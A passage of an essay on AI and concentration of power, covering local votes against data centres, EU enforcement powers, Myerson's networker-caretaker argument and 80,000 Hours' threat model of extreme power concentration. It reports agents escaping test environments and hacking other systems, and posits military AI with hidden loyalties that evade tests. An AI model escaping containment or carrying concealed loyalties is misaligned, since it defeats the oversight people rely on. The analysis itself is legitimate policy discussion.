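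Local voters can stop a company from building a data centre. Holmes (2026) argues that AI depends on land, water, electricity and local permission, so communities near data centres have some control over it. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures CNBC counted across 10 states. According to Capital B, a news site, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

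These votes show that money doesn't always decide a local election, but they give residents control over a site, not the industry. A company that loses in one county can build in another or in Abu Dhabi. Towns could get better terms by negotiating together over electricity prices or a share of tax revenue, as long as they didn't undercut one another. Some projects would still bring enough jobs and tax revenue to be worth accepting.

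The European Union can regulate AI companies whose data centres are elsewhere. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate is about $2 billion. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission's powers don't depend on American politics, but developers could respond by keeping some models out of Europe.

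In 2026, the AI industry's opponents can vote, sue and win, and its own leaders disagree about regulation, so the industry does not resemble Venice after 1297. It is harder to say whether this would still be true if AI became much more capable.

### Myerson on networkers and caretakers

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, begins by dividing workers into networkers and caretakers, a distinction that became obvious during the COVID-19 pandemic. Networkers could work from home because they mainly process information and send it to other people. Caretakers, such as nurses and plumbers, had to be physically present. AI can in principle do any job that consists of receiving and sending information, so networkers are more at risk.

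Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics, thinks this reverses an earlier trend. Motors replaced human muscle, and fast communication made human brains more useful. Large organisations needed many educated people to run them, and the growth of this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI replaces administrators, fewer people could direct larger organisations.

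As a protection, Myerson proposes strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. In earlier work on federalism, he argued that local office lets politicians prove themselves to voters before they seek national power, which gives voters more alternatives to the current leaders. Like Carvalho, he expects AI to weaken people's reasons to learn, and he suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education.

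The link between office work and democracy is plausible but hard to prove. Many countries became democratic while they were getting richer and more urban, which makes the effect of office work hard to isolate. Some countries with large educated middle classes, such as the Soviet Union, were dictatorships for decades. Care workers can also organise, and they have leverage because a hospital can't easily replace its nurses during a strike. They will lose that leverage if robots become good enough to do their work.

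Local government has limits too. A town council can refuse a building permit, but it can't inspect a frontier model or tax a company's worldwide profits. Myerson's proposal is better suited to preserving political competition than to controlling AI directly.

### How far concentration could go

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* considers a much worse outcome, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It argues that large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. But a small group with millions of AI workers wouldn't have to persuade anyone that its project was acceptable.

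The group could seize power directly. If a country's military relied on AI systems, someone might train those systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, or give them a hidden loyalty that tests failed to detect. Mature democracies almost never have coups, partly because many soldiers would have to take part, a safeguard that automated forces would remove.

Wealth could have a similar effect without a coup. No company now earns as much as 1 percent of world income, according to 80,000 Hours, but a developer with a monopoly on very capable AI might outgrow everyone else. Even if a company started with 1 percent of the world economy and doubled its size relative to the rest every year, it would need a little over 13 years to reach 99 percent. It would have to keep its monopoly all that time, but leading closed models now stay only a few months ahead of open ones.

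People might also fail to notice what was happening. If most voters relied on AI assistants for political information, a slight bias in favour of the companies that made them could weaken opposition. Even without such a bias, change might come too fast for elections every few years to keep up.

80,000 Hours accepts that power may stay distributed anyway. AI might not speed up its own development enough to give one company a lasting lead, and people who hold power today, including voters, will try to keep it. Would-be dictators might also distrust AI systems that could turn on them. Events in 2026 support part of this, because competition between developers is strong and voters have won victories. But Amodei writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, which weakens the first reason.

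Another objection is that concentration might make AI safer. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to skip safety tests, and fewer people would have access to dangerous models. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become that developer could be very dangerous, and that regulation and international agreements can reduce the same risks without a monopoly. This seems right, although it assumes rival governments can reach such agreements.

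Rules that stop a company from seizing power can make it easier for officials to seize it. Suppose a president could block any model and was the only person to see the evaluators' reports. He could approve models from friendly companies and block the rest, much as the Venetian council reserved trade for its own members. Congress could make this harder by requiring evaluators to send their reports to its committees as well, and by letting developers challenge a refusal in court.
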